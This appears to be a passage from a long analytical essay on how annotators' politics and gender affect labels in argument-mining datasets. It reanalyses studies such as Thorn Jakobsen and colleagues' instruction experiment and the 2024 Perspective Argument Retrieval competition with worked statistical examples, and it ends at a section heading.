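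Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues expected politics to matter partly because people judge arguments by how they feel about the conclusion, a bias that Taber and Lodge found. This bias would lead each group to accept its own side's arguments more often, but it does not explain why one group accepts more sentences overall. The researchers also cite work suggesting that conservatives are more prone to confirmation bias and more reluctant to follow complex guidelines. Annotators who skipped the extra requirements would accept more sentences under the demanding instructions, but the study did not measure willingness to follow guidelines, and the explanation fits conservative women poorly.

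Conservatives, or some of them, may simply say yes more often. In *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), right-leaning workers labelled 41.5% of tweets as misogynistic hate speech in the first phase and 68.1% in the second, compared with 28.9% and 45.4% for left-leaning workers. One might have expected left-leaning workers to use this label more, so a general readiness among right-leaning workers to say yes is at least plausible.

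The pilot for the four-instruction experiment showed the opposite pattern. It used the same sentences and instructions on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Averaged over the four instructions, liberal women accepted 71% of the sentences, conservative women 64%, conservative men 46% and liberal men 45%. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues warn against concluding much from these figures because the groups were badly unbalanced. For example, a single liberal woman labelled all 600 sentences under the evidence instruction.

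They nevertheless report that liberal women and conservative men disagreed most in the pilot, as in the main study. But average agreement in the pilot was slightly lower between liberal women and liberal men (0.639) than between liberal women and conservative men (0.641), where 1 is perfect agreement. Liberal women therefore disagreed with men about equally, whether the men were liberal or conservative. Some groups had so few annotators that personal habits could produce either this pattern or the one they report.

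The main study divided the work among many more people, so one unusual annotator has less effect on the group averages. But nobody labelled enough sentences to reveal their individual habits. *Justification of Emotional Appeal in Computational Argumentation* (2026) gives this problem as a reason for not modelling annotators' subjectivity at all, because without enough repeated judgements per person, researchers can't distinguish a personal tendency from the peculiarities of the items.

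### Equal rates with low agreement

Under the any-claim instruction, the groups accepted sentences at similar rates but often accepted different ones. Suppose two groups each accept 60 out of 100 sentences and have 40 of those in common. Each group then accepts 20 that the other rejects, and both reject the remaining 20. They agree on 60 sentences, eight more than expected by chance, so kappa is about 0.17 even though the acceptance rates are identical.

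Agreement was also low under the other instructions. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues found that kappa between women and men, or between liberals and conservatives, reached only about 0.2. The projects that wrote the stance and evidence instructions had reported kappas of 0.58 and 0.45, respectively. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues take the drop as a sign that social groups interpret instructions differently.

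That inference is weak because the study has no baseline for agreement within a group. Only one liberal woman labelled each sentence under each instruction, so nobody can tell whether two liberal women would have agreed more than a liberal woman and a conservative man. *Consistency is Key* (2023) found that even individual annotators gave inconsistent answers when they labelled the same items again. The older figures also make agreement in the earlier projects look higher than it was. Levy and colleagues used software to filter out the least reliable tenth of the labels before calculating their 0.58.

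For example, annotators disagreed about a sentence in the minimum wage set that describes the academic debate as a war over obscure differences of method. All four annotators with the any-claim instruction called it a claim. Under the stance instruction, both liberals rejected it and both conservatives accepted it, although the conservative woman read it as opposing the minimum wage and the conservative man read it as supporting it. Under the reasons and evidence instructions, only the conservative man accepted it. This matches the overall pattern, but each verdict comes from one person. Other sentences, including a plain description of how cloning works, split the groups in no obvious political order.

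### Whose labels the original dataset resembled

Stab and co-authors' collection had a label for each of the 600 sentences, so Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues could check which group's labels were closest to the originals. Liberals matched the original labels best under three of the four instructions. Under the reasons instruction, which Stab and co-authors had used, liberal women matched best. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues infer that the original annotators were probably liberal and mostly female.

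Liberal women also agreed most with the other groups, which offers another explanation for why they matched the original labels best, one the researchers partly acknowledge. A label that combines several people's votes tends to resemble the group closest to the consensus, so this could have happened even if few of the original annotators were liberal women. Only a record of who those annotators were could settle the matter.

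The study then trained language models on about 17,000 other sentences from the collection and scored them against each group's new labels. The main one was BERT, which Google released in 2018. The measure was F1, the harmonic mean of two shares: how many of the sentences that the model accepted the annotators accepted too, and how many of the annotators' accepted sentences the model found. BERT's scores were:

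| Instruction | Liberal women | Liberal men | Conservative women | Conservative men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any claim | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Stance | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| Reasons | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Evidence | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.58 |

BERT scored lowest, or tied for lowest, against conservative men's labels under every instruction, but only by a few points. It scored 0.80 against the original labels, so switching to any group's new labels lowered its score far more than the choice of group did. Under the reasons instruction, BERT matched conservative women slightly better than liberal women, which is evidence against the theory that the original dataset had a liberal female outlook. The gap between groups was widest under the any-claim instruction, where their acceptance rates did not differ significantly, so similar acceptance rates did not guarantee that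 a model would match the groups equally well.

The apparently much larger effect in a smaller experiment is hard to interpret. The researchers trained BERT on one group's labels for one topic and tested it on the same group's labels for the other topic. Averaged over all pairs of instructions, the F1 score was 0.69 for conservative men and 0.55 for liberal women. A model can get a high F1 score by accepting most sentences if the annotators also accept most of them. For example, if a group accepts two thirds of the sentences, a model that accepts all of them scores 0.80. The conservative men's high score may therefore reflect how often they accepted sentences rather than a clearer idea of what an argument is.

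Modern language models may not reproduce these gaps. BERT is tiny by current standards, and models of its generation often learned little about arguments themselves. *Spurious correlations in cross-topic argument mining*, which has the same first author, found that a model restricted to grammatical words and a few other common words beat a leading system on unfamiliar topics.

### Bias, disagreement and the choice of annotators

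Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues conclude that developers should mitigate bias, not disagreement. By bias they mean systematic differences between groups. Random disagreement shrinks as more people vote on a sentence, but a systematic difference remains as long as the mix of people stays the same.

In a hypothetical example, 45% of liberals and 65% of conservatives would accept a borderline sentence. In a pool that is 80% liberal, the expected share of acceptances is 0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 65% = 49%. In an evenly split pool, it is 55%. With enough voters, the majority rejects the sentence in the first pool and accepts it in the second. Adding more annotators from the first pool would make the rejection more certain.

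Their standard of fairness has a serious gap, however. It requires each group to accept sentences at the same rate, which two groups can do while favouring opposite sides. Suppose liberals accept 70 out of 100 sentences for a higher minimum wage and 50 out of 100 against it, and conservatives do the reverse. Both groups accept 120 out of 200, yet each accepts its own side's sentences 20 percentage points more often. This pattern appeared among the Swiss readers, and the any-claim result cannot rule it out. The original collection records which side each argument takes, and the new labels are public, so a reanalysis could look for this pattern.

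In the closest study to a replication, *Reducing annotator bias by belief elicitation*, Thorn Jakobsen, Bjerre-Nielsen and Böhm (2024) asked 1,590 Democrats and Republicans whether statements were arguments. Supporters of each party were more likely to call their own side's statements arguments, but this tendency was weaker when they predicted other people's answers. The experiments show that partisanship can affect this judgement. But because the researchers chose statements likely to divide the parties, the results are a poor guide to how often it does so in an ordinary dataset.

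The 2022 results suggest balancing gender and politics jointly when recruiting annotators. A pool with equal numbers of liberals and conservatives could still contain hardly any conservative men, the group that stood out most. Several people from each group should also label each sentence, so that researchers can compare disagreement between groups with disagreement within them.

It is uncertain how far results from these groups generalise. The study left out political moderates and non-binary people. About 75% of its annotators were white and 86% were college-educated, so it provides little evidence about groups such as conservatives without a degree. It also covered only two topics and pooled them in its tests. If politics drives the gap, the gap should probably be wider for the minimum wage than for a description of cell nuclei, which could be checked using the public data.

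The instructions with the smallest political gap are not necessarily the best, because a search engine trained on any-claim labels would return opinions unrelated to the user's question. Developers who need relevant arguments have to mention the topic in their instructions, but they can state it as a proposal, such as "The minimum wage should rise to $15", so that annotators know what the arguments are supporting or opposing.

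Choosing the right concept may help more than adding detail to its definition. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) gave 354 Americans randomly chosen definitions of four kinds of media bias and had each person rate six news articles from 1 to 6. Average ratings of "linguistic bias" were 3.77 when the definition concerned word choice, 3.40 when it concerned grammar that hides or shifts responsibility, and 2.97 when it concerned demeaning labels. Longer versions of the same definitions changed the ratings of linguistic bias only slightly and had no detectable effect on ratings of the other three kinds.

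Participants' politics had almost no effect on their ratings in that experiment. Wessel and colleagues estimated the effect to be within 0.10 points on the rating scale, which seems to conflict with the results on arguments. But the articles came from left-wing, centrist and right-wing outlets. If liberals saw more bias in right-wing articles and conservatives saw more in left-wing ones, the differences would largely cancel out when averaged over all articles. So it is unlikely that one political group rated everything as more biased, but each group may still have been harsher on the other side's press.

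Wessel and colleagues recommend publishing the exact text of every definition. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (Ruggeri, Misino and colleagues, 2024) goes further and proposes recording which guidelines apply to each item. Researchers could then see whether liberals and conservatives rejected the sentence about small shops for the same reason, or whether one group thought it took no side and the other thought it lacked support.

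## Which labelling questions divide annotators by politics and which do not

Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues varied the instructions for a single task, which was to find arguments. Other researchers have asked politically mixed groups of annotators different kinds of questions. The political divide is clearest when annotators report how a text affected them. When they describe what a text contains or guess who wrote it, the political differences are small or hard to distinguish from ordinary disagreement.

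Four studies asked annotators different kinds of questions. *Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (Stanley, Datta and colleagues, 2026) asked about comments on COVID-19 vaccines. *P1SCO* (Cercas Curry, De Francisci Morales and Aiello, 2026) asked which social purposes a comment served. *What Sounds “Right” to Me?* (Shen and Rosé, 2021) had people guess a writer's politics, and *Challenge or Empower* (El Baff, Wachsmuth and colleagues, 2018) asked readers how newspaper editorials had affected them.

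| Study | Question | Annotators and texts | Difference by politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanley and colleagues | Whom is the comment about? Is that person vaccinated? Does that person regret it? | 201 US citizens, 2,000 comments | Significant but tiny on the first question, not significant on the other two |
| Cercas Curry and colleagues | Which of ten social dimensions does the comment show? | 543 people from the US and UK, 6,000 comments | Described as significant, with no figure in the text |
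| Shen and Rosé | Which of two posts is more likely to come from a left-wing (or right-wing) writer? | 158 US workers, 630 pairs of posts | Left and right gave different majority answers on 28% of pairs |
| El Baff and colleagues | How did the editorial affect you? | 24 US readers, 1,000 editorials | Significant |

### Whom a vaccine comment is about

Stanley and colleagues took comments from the YouTube channels of Fox News, CNN and MSNBC, deliberately including many that seemed to express regret about vaccination. One Democrat, one Republican and one Independent labelled each comment, and each annotator labelled about 30. Annotators first said whether the comment was about its writer, another specific person, or nobody in particular. If it was about someone, they said whether that person was vaccinated and, if so, whether that person regretted it.

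The three camps differed on the first question, about the subject of a sentence (chi-square 22.85, p = 0.0001), but not significantly on vaccination (1.69, p = 0.43) or regret (3.15, p = 0.21). This is the reverse of what one might expect, since regret about vaccines is more politically charged than the subject of a sentence. Stanley and colleagues do not report which camp favoured which answer, so it is hard to say what political motive, if any, explains the difference.

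The effect is also tiny. Cramér's V converts a chi-square into a measure of association from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect):

V = √(χ² / (N × (k − 1)))

Here N is the number of labels and k is the number of camps or the number of possible answers, whichever is smaller. If all 6,000 labels were used in the test, V is √(22.85 / 12,000), or about 0.04.

It is also less certain that the effect exists than the p-value implies, because the test treats all 6,000 labels as independent although they came from only 201 people. If two labels by the same person correlate at just 0.05, the correction applied above to the four-instruction experiment divides the chi-square by 1 + 29 × 0.05 = 2.45, which lowers it to 9.3 and raises p to about 0.05. As in that experiment, every group labelled the same texts, which offsets some of this. But Stanley and colleagues did not model individual annotators, so a few people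 with unusual habits could have caused the difference.

Democrats and Republicans nevertheless agreed on the first question as well as all three camps did together, with a kappa of 0.509 in both cases. This is compatible with the chi-square result because kappa depends on how many comments the camps label differently, while chi-square depends on how often each camp gives each answer overall.

Suppose Democrats label 400 of the 2,000 comments as being about nobody in particular, and Republicans label 480 that way. They disagree about 300 comments, with 110 labelled this way only by Democrats and 190 only by Republicans. The chi-square is 9.3, with a p of about 0.002, and kappa is 0.56. If the 300 disagreements instead split evenly and both groups use the label 400 times, the chi-square drops to zero, but kappa is slightly lower, at 0.53. Disagreements that lean one way can therefore produce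 a statistically significant political difference without reducing agreement.

Each comment had one annotator from each camp, so any two people who labelled the same comment belonged to different camps. The overall kappa is therefore in effect an average of the kappas for the three pairs of camps (0.509, 0.514 and 0.505), and it is unsurprising that they match. Like the four-instruction experiment, the study has no figure for agreement within a camp to compare these with.

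The result for regret is only weak evidence that politics made no difference to that label. Annotators reached the regret question only if they had said that the comment was about a vaccinated person, and all other comments counted as showing no regret. The final label therefore combines three judgements, and a political difference in one could cancel out a difference in another. For example, the Democrat counted "i caught covid wit da vaccine" as regret, but the Republican and the Independent did not. They may have seen no regret in it or thought it unclear whether the writer was vaccinated. Republicans and Independents agreed least on regret (0.37), less than Democrats and Republicans did (0.42), which does not fit a simple left-right divide.

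Detailed instructions may also have limited the influence of politics. Annotators had to record the feelings of the person in the comment and ignore the commenter's opinion. They had examples for every answer and could choose "unclear" when in doubt. The Swiss readers who picked relevant arguments had no comparable guidance.

### The social dimensions of a comment

P1SCO has the largest sample of the four, with 28,775 annotations, and models several personal traits at once. Annotators read randomly selected comments from Instagram, YouTube and Reddit and ticked any of ten dimensions they saw. These included knowledge (exchanging ideas or information), support (giving emotional or practical help) and conflict (diverging views).

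Cercas Curry and colleagues fitted a mixed-effects model for each label. This kind of regression estimates the effect of each trait and can allow for differences between individual annotators or comments. The traits were gender, nationality, age, education, ethnicity, five personality scores and political position (left, centre or right). The platform a comment came from had the strongest effect. Cercas Curry and colleagues call the effects of personal traits modest and single out gender, age and education. Their conclusion also lists political ideology as a significant predictor, but the paper gives the coefficients only in a chart.

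A few significant results for politics would be weak evidence of a political divide. The models covered 12 labels (the ten dimensions, "other" and "none"), and each compared the largest political group with each of the other two, making 24 tests. At a threshold of 0.05, about one of them should be significant by chance. Cercas Curry and colleagues mention no correction for this, and they don't specify whether the models allowed for differences between annotators, between comments or both. They report agreement within each gender and nationality but not within each political group.

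Random comments, many of them replies to Instagram influencers, also give annotators little to disagree about politically, so the results are a poor guide to contested issues. They do show another difference between groups in how readily they apply labels at all, with men ticking 1.83 labels per comment on average and women 1.70.

### A writer's politics

Shen and Rosé studied a far more political subject. They paired Reddit posts that discussed the same politician, party or ideology, one by a left-leaning writer and one by a right-leaning writer. They inferred the writers' politics from the forums they took part in. Workers on Mechanical Turk then chose the post more likely to come from the left, or from the right. Of the 158 who passed a screening test, 89 leaned left, 43 leaned right and 26 were in the centre.

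The majority answers of left-leaning and right-leaning workers differed on 28.15% of pairs, more than for any other two groups. Shen and Rosé conclude that annotators' ideology contributes heavily to the variation in their judgements. But two groups with no obvious political difference, workers who did not use Reddit and those who used it only for non-political purposes, differed almost as often, on 26.47% of pairs.

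Ordinary disagreement could account for most of the 28%, judging by the agreement figures. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.388 across all workers, so they disagreed 61.2% as often as chance would predict. With two equally common answers, chance disagreement is 50%, so two workers picked at random would differ on about 31% of pairs. Majority answers usually vary less than individual ones, but the right-leaning "majority" was often a single person. Each worker judged 18 pairs from the main set, so 43 right-leaning workers gave 774 answers on 630 pairs, about 1.2 per pair.

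Agreement within each camp was also not clearly higher than agreement overall, as it should have been if ideology strongly affected the answers. Alpha was 0.43 among left-leaning workers and 0.37 among right-leaning ones, and the overall figure fell between the two. The two camps matched the politics that Shen and Rosé had inferred for the writers about equally often (70% and 67% of answers). Shen and Rosé found statistically significant differences between the groups' majority answers but did not model individual workers.

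Shen and Rosé found that left- and right-leaning workers disagreed on 54% of pairs about the Republican Party and 39% of those about Joe Biden, although the 21 parties, people and other subjects averaged only 30 pairs each. Workers were also reluctant to attribute abusive posts to their own side. For example, right-leaning workers were less likely than left-leaning ones to think that an abusive post about Biden came from the right. Shen and Rosé suggest that social desirability, the wish to make a good impression, may affect such answers even when the question is not about the annotator.

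The same reluctance could affect relevance labels. A reader embarrassed by a crude argument for their own side might label it irrelevant. Rejecting their own side's arguments for this political reason would make readers look less partisan than they are.

### How a text affected its reader

El Baff and colleagues deliberately asked about personal reactions. They used a Pew Research Center quiz to select 12 liberals and 12 conservatives, who read *New York Times* editorials from 2005 to 2007. For each editorial, three liberals and three conservatives answered the question "How did the news editorial affect you?" on a five-point scale from "It strongly challenged my stance" to "It strongly reinforced my stance". Liberals and conservatives disagreed significantly, and annotators agreed only with people who had similar political beliefs.

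The question makes this result almost inevitable. If an editorial calls for stricter gun laws, a liberal may report that it reinforced her stance and a conservative that it challenged his, even if they agree completely about what it argues and how well. Ideology therefore predicts these labels, but they depend on the reader's own views as much as on the text. There were also only 24 readers, who each judged 250 editorials on average, so one person's habits could noticeably affect a political group's results.

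El Baff and colleagues use the disagreement to define quality. They rate an editorial highly if it challenges both camps, or if it challenges one and reinforces the other. More than 5% of the editorials met this standard, but only 1% changed anyone's stance. A majority vote among the six readers would have hidden this pattern, since three readers who felt challenged and three who felt reinforced would produce a tie.

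The more personal wordings of the Swiss study's instruction were much like El Baff and colleagues' question, so a political divide would not be surprising. The question "Would this argument help anyone decide the issue?" is closer to questions about what a text contains, for which the evidence of a political divide is weaker.

Liberals and conservatives may also react differently to arguments for the same conclusion. In *The Moral Debater*, Alshomary, El Baff and colleagues (2022) built a system that generates arguments for a chosen position and emphasises chosen moral values. Three liberals and three conservatives ranked arguments by how effectively each one challenged or reinforced their own stance. The liberals valued arguments about care and fairness most, especially when they opposed their own view. The conservatives valued these too, but gave more weight to loyalty, authority and purity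 when an argument challenged their stance than when it reinforced it.

This fits one explanation for the Swiss results, that people with different politics disagree about which values are central to an issue. Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that their study was small, and results from six readers can only suggest such a pattern.

### Arguments judged by people with known stances

The most direct evidence would come from a study that recorded both annotators' relevance judgments and their views on the issue. For *Argument Search: Assessing Argument Relevance* (2019), Martin Potthast and co-authors had 40 student volunteers grade 494 arguments from debate portals on relevance, from 1 to 4, and on three kinds of quality, and recorded each student's stance on the topic. But as Romberg and colleagues note, only one student judged each argument, so nobody can compare how a supporter and an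 opponent would have graded the same argument.

Researchers could still check whether students gave higher relevance grades to arguments for their own side, but the result would be hard to interpret. About 80% of the students voted for left-wing or green parties, so most of them probably took the same side on many topics, and that side's arguments may have been more relevant. For half of the topics, the researchers also assigned the students a stance, so favouring arguments for it would show only that the students had followed instructions.

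*How Will I Argue?* (Brenneis, Behrendt and Harmeling, 2021) collected views on more than 900 arguments from over 600 German internet users. The users rated how far an argument matched their own conviction and how strong it was. Researchers can use these separate ratings, which the Swiss study lacked, to calculate how closely perceived strength follows agreement and to check whether people ever call an argument strong while rejecting it. However, strength belongs to effectiveness in the taxonomy of argument quality, so even a close link between strength and agreement would be only indirect evidence about relevance.

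Brenneis and colleagues gathered the data to evaluate recommender systems that predict which arguments a person will find convincing. Such a system can do better than recommending the same popular arguments to everyone only if people's tastes differ predictably. Those differences could come from politics, but the system would work equally well if they came from individual preferences for statistics or personal stories.

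A 2016 collection by Ivan Habernal and Iryna Gurevych allows a cleaner test of whether stance affects judgement. About 3,900 US crowd workers stated their own position on a topic and chose the more convincing of two arguments. As El Baff and colleagues point out, both arguments took the same side, so a worker could not choose one just because it supported the right conclusion. Five workers judged each of the 16,000 pairs, so supporters and opponents of a conclusion probably often judged the same pair. If the two groups preferred different arguments, their stance would have affected more than their willingness to endorse their own side.

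### What argument datasets record about their annotators

Few datasets permit this kind of analysis. Romberg and colleagues reviewed 103 datasets on argument quality and found that only 24 keep individual annotators' labels and only three report the annotators' political views. Two datasets include both individual labels and each annotator's politics. One is El Baff and colleagues' collection of editorials. For the other, from 2017, Stephanie Lukin and co-authors had a representative sample of 637 Americans record whether arguments from social media changed their stance.

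People labelled at least part of 85 of the datasets, and the researchers disclosed nothing about these annotators for 45 of them. Researchers most often chose students or whoever else was available, doing so for 22 datasets. They tried to balance or represent some characteristic, such as gender or political ideology, for only five. The review leaves out labels that record only whether a text is on topic, so these figures do not cover ordinary search collections.

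In three datasets, researchers excluded annotators whose labels were inconsistent with other annotators' labels. This removes careless annotators, but it can also remove a political minority. Suppose eight of ten annotators are left-wing and politics affects the labels. The two right-wing annotators will disagree with the others most often, so the rule will probably exclude them first. Agreement will then rise, and the labels will look more reliable even though they represent fewer points of view.

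### How far one group's ratings can miss another's

Romberg and colleagues also calculated how much the choice of annotators could matter. They compared experts, students and crowd workers who had rated the same arguments, not political camps. They imagined a model that had learned one group's average rating of every argument perfectly, and then scored it against another group's averages. For groups A and B and n arguments, the model's error is

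error = (1/n) × Σ |mean rating by A − mean rating by B|

The study used the 304 texts from the taxonomy project. The original three experts had scored them from 1 to 3, and up to ten students and ten crowd workers later scored each text. Even a model that had perfectly learned one group's average scores made errors when tested against another group's. The largest was 0.714 points, more than a third of the scale's range, between experts and students judging effectiveness. In a second collection, of 538 arguments, experts and crowd workers differed by up to 0.751 points, again on effectiveness. These errors came from differences between the groups, so improving the model could not remove them.

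Some of the error would appear even if all the annotators came from a single group, because averages of a few scores are imprecise. Suppose individual scores for a text have a standard deviation of 0.7 points. The averages of three people and of ten people from the same population would then typically differ by about

0.8 × √(0.7²/3 + 0.7²/10) ≈ 0.37

where 0.8 converts the standard deviation of the difference into its average size. Under this assumption, chance alone would produce about half of the 0.714. Romberg and colleagues give no such baseline for the errors.

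The measure also combines differences in strictness with differences in ranking. If students scored every text 0.7 points higher than the experts, search engines trained on the two sets of scores would still return the texts in the same order. But the groups' scores for overall quality differed in more than strictness. Experts and crowd workers followed the same general trend, while the students' averages bore almost no relation to either group's.

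Romberg and colleagues repeated the comparison with the full distribution of scores instead of the averages. They used the Wasserstein distance, the average distance that scores have to move to turn one group's distribution into the other's. In rating points, this distance can't be smaller than the gap between the averages, because moving a group's average by 0.7 points requires moving its scores by at least 0.7 points on average. The published distances for the 304 texts were between 0.155 and 0.195, so they must be on a different scale. Their smaller size is not evidence that a model transfers better between groups if it predicts the full distribution.

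Researchers could make the same calculation for political camps and add the missing baseline. Suppose three liberals and three conservatives grade the relevance of every argument in a collection. Six people can be split into two groups of three in ten ways. Only one split separates the camps, and the other nine serve as the baseline. If the error between the two groups' average grades is no larger for the political split than for the others, politics makes no detectable difference to those averages. If it is larger, the excess measures how much lower a search engine trained on one camp's labels would score when the other camp judged it.

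## The 2024 competition: search systems asked to match a person's profile

If people with different politics find different arguments relevant, a search engine could give each of them a different list. In 2024, Falk and colleagues ran a competition called Perspective Argument Retrieval to test how well systems could do this. Six teams entered. Their systems were good at finding arguments on a question, and most could match arguments to a type of person when the data listed each author's traits. When the systems had to infer those traits from the text, they did little better on the two election tests than a system that ignored traits.

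### Three tasks and one collection

In the first task, a system received only a political question, such as whether to tax foods containing sugar, and had to find arguments that answered it. In the second, the query also named one trait, such as "aged 18 to 34", and every argument came with its author's profile. The system had to return arguments that answered the question and whose authors had that trait. The third task kept the trait in the query but removed the profiles, so the system had to infer from an argument's wording whether its author had the trait.

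The third task is closest to ordinary search, because most texts come without a profile of the writer. It also needs less computing than the second task, where a system that reads the trait as part of the text has to process the whole collection again for each trait.

The competition used roughly 41,000 arguments that Falk and colleagues had collected from Smartvote, in German, French and Italian, each at least 50 characters long. Each profile listed the author's gender, age group, residence (city or countryside), civil status, denomination, political attitude and important issues. Teams could train their systems on 35 questions from the 2019 election and tune them on ten more. There were three tests: 15 other questions from 2019, 62 questions from 2023, and the 27 questions for which the 22 readers had chosen relevant arguments.

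In the two election tests, an argument counted as relevant if it was written in reply to the question and, in the second and third tasks, its author had the requested trait. This provides thousands of labels without annotators, so no annotator's politics can affect them. But the labels record who wrote an argument and which question it replied to, not whether it helps anyone answer that question.

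*Exploring Large Language Models in Argument Retrieval for Content- and Demographic-Relevance* (Günzler, 2025), a University of Hamburg thesis, illustrates the labels with a query for arguments by Protestant authors on whether the Swiss federal government should do more to help foreigners integrate. One Protestant politician wrote that foreigners should actively work at their own integration. Another politician, of unknown denomination, wrote that foreigners have to do more to integrate. They make nearly the same point, but the second argument can't count as relevant because its author isn't known to be Protestant. Neither text mentions religion, so a system in the third task could only guess which argument was relevant.

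Günzler also marks one Protestant's argument as not addressing the question. This is presumably the argument that political participation helps foreigners integrate, which reads like a reply to a question about voting rights. A reader interested in integration might still find it relevant.

### Four ways to score a list

The organisers scored the top 4, 8, 16 and 20 results of each list and averaged the four scores. They used two measures of relevance, one of diversity and one of fairness.

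Precision at k is the share of the first k results that are relevant. The second relevance measure was nDCG, which Touché also uses and which gives more credit to relevant results near the top. The diversity measure, alpha-nDCG, reduces that credit when earlier relevant results cover the same trait. It multiplies the credit by (1 − α)ʳ, where r is the number of earlier relevant results whose authors share the trait and α sets the size of the penalty. With α at 0.5, the second relevant argument by a man gets half its usual credit and the third gets a quarter.

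Suppose a system is asked about the sugar tax and returns four arguments. Men wrote the first three, which all address the question. A woman wrote the fourth, which is about something else.

| Rank | Author | On the question? | Credit in nDCG | Credit in alpha-nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Man | Yes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | Man | Yes | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| 3 | Man | Yes | 0.50 | 0.13 |
| 4 | Woman | No | 0 | 0 |
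| Total | | | 2.13 | 1.44 |

Precision at 4 is 0.75. If the collection has plenty of relevant arguments by both men and women, the best possible totals are 2.56 for nDCG and 2.10 for alpha-nDCG. The list therefore scores 0.83 for relevance and 0.69 for diversity.

The fairness measure compares a group's share of the results, f, with its share of the whole collection, F:

divergence = f × log₂(f / F) + (1 − f) × log₂((1 − f) / (1 − F))

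A score of 0 means the two shares are equal, which counts as perfectly fair. If women wrote a quarter of the collection, the list above scores 0 at the fourth position, even though the only argument by a woman doesn't address the question. If men had written all four, the score would be 0.42. The full measure repeats this calculation at several positions and gives less weight to those further down.

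Precision does not depend on the order of the results, so moving the woman's stray argument to the top would leave it at 0.75, while nDCG would fall to 0.61. Neither measure depends on who wrote the arguments. The fairness measure does not account for relevance, and Günzler points out that a high divergence can mean either that a system favours the majority or that it shows more arguments from a minority. Falk and colleagues add that a list can be fair by this standard and still very rarely show a small group's arguments, because the target is the group's share of the collection.

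Alpha-nDCG rewards a range of authors, but four authors of different ages could all make the same point about obesity. It also depends heavily on relevance, because an irrelevant argument scores zero whoever wrote it. The competition ranked teams separately on relevance and diversity, and the order was the same in both. For each of the top three teams, the diversity score was about 95% of the relevance score, so the diversity ranking added little information.

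### Results with and without profiles

A team from the University of Twente won with an average nDCG of 70.7 out of 100. The standard baseline scored 44.5. This baseline was Sentence-BERT (SBERT), a model that converts each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It ranks arguments by how close they are to the query. These are the averages of nine scores, one for each task on each test:

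| Test | Task | Baseline | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 election | Question alone | 98.6 | 99.9 |
| | Trait stated | 22.2 | 89.5 |
| | Trait implied | 20.2 | 21.3 |
| 2023 election | Question alone | 85.5 | 93.6 |
| | Trait stated | 14.8 | 82.3 |
| | Trait implied | 13.6 | 14.9 |
| Readers' choices | Question alone | 63.7 | 94.4 |
| | Trait stated | 40.6 | 79.8 |
| | Trait implied | 40.9 | 65.5 |

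On the 2019 test, SBERT almost always found arguments on the right question. Its score fell to 22.2 when authors also had to have the right trait. The organisers had attached each author's full profile to the argument, but this raised the score by only two points. SBERT compares texts by their overall meaning, and one matching trait in a full profile has little effect on that.

Most teams avoided the problem by removing every argument whose author lacked the trait and then searching the rest as in the first task. This works well, but it is ordinary database filtering and requires no understanding of how perspective affects argument. Much of Twente's overall lead comes from this filter. Its nine scores total about 236 points more than the baseline's, and 172 of those points come from the second task.

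The overall averages can also be misleading because the organisers counted a missing entry as zero. BM25, an older method that ranks arguments by the words they share with the query, finished last with an overall average of 19.5, but it ran only on the first task, where it averaged 58.5 against 82.6 for SBERT.

Scores were lower for 2023 than for 2019. Falk and colleagues attribute this to new subjects such as Covid and the war in Ukraine. The 2023 test also had about half as many arguments per question, so there were fewer right answers to find. And they suspect that one team's language model was trained on some of the 2019 data, which would have raised its 2019 score.

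### How close the third task came to guessing

The scores for implied traits look poor, but they need a baseline of their own. Suppose that a share p of the arguments on a question come from authors with the requested trait. A system finds the right question but pays no attention to the trait, so each position holds a matching author with probability p. If the collection has at least k matching arguments, the expected score is

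expected nDCG = Σ [p / log₂(i + 1)] / Σ [1 / log₂(i + 1)] = p

where i runs from 1 to k. Günzler calculated how often an argument's author had the trait in the query: 18.2% of the time in the 2019 test and 13.4% in the 2023 test. A system that ignored the trait should therefore score about 18 and 13.

The baseline scored 20.2 and 13.6, and the best teams scored 21.3 and 14.9. The small excess over 18 and 13 may not reflect any skill at recognising authors. When few authors have a trait, there may be fewer than k matching arguments, which lowers the best possible total and so raises every system's score. The comparison is also approximate because Günzler's percentages are averages over all arguments, not only those on the question. Still, it makes it unlikely that these systems had learned to recognise a person's perspective from a short text.

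### Why the readers' test stands apart

The third test judged relevance by the choices of the 22 readers instead of by authorship, and scores changed considerably. The baseline fell to 63.7 on the first task and rose to 40.9 on the third. Falk and colleagues conclude that systems perform poorly when relevance depends on readers instead of authors, particularly in the first two tasks. But the difference in the number of arguments could by itself produce much of this pattern.

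By the organisers' counts, the 2019 test had about 400 arguments per question and the 2023 test about 210. The readers' test had 20 per question, 540 in total, and systems also had to search more than 20,000 training arguments. In 2019, a system could get a perfect score for its top 20 results by returning any 20 of the 400 arguments on a question. In the readers' test, it had to find all 20 and rank any that readers had rejected below the others. A system could therefore score worse even if readers' judgements were no harder to predict.

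The third task probably became easier for a different reason. An author belongs to only one age group, so in the election tests most arguments are wrong answers for any one age group. But readers from several age groups can choose the same argument, which makes it a right answer for all of those groups. Ignoring the trait then lowers a system's score much less.

Suppose that each reader picks eight of the 20 arguments at random, and that an argument counts as relevant to a trait if at least one reader with that trait picks it. If five readers share a trait, there is a 92% chance (1 − 0.6⁵) that at least one of them picks a given argument, so nearly all the arguments on the question would count as relevant to that trait. Falk and colleagues do not explain how they combined the choices of readers who shared a trait, so the size of this effect is uncertain. They do acknowledge that the smaller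 collection helps to explain the better results on the third task.

Even the size of the collection is in doubt. Günzler, who worked with the competition's files, counts 2,349 arguments in the readers' test, which would be 87 per question. A cleaner comparison would have a system rank only the 20 arguments that readers saw for each question, then score that ranking twice, once by the authors' traits and once by the readers' choices. Any difference between the scores would then come from the labels.

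### Style, content and important issues

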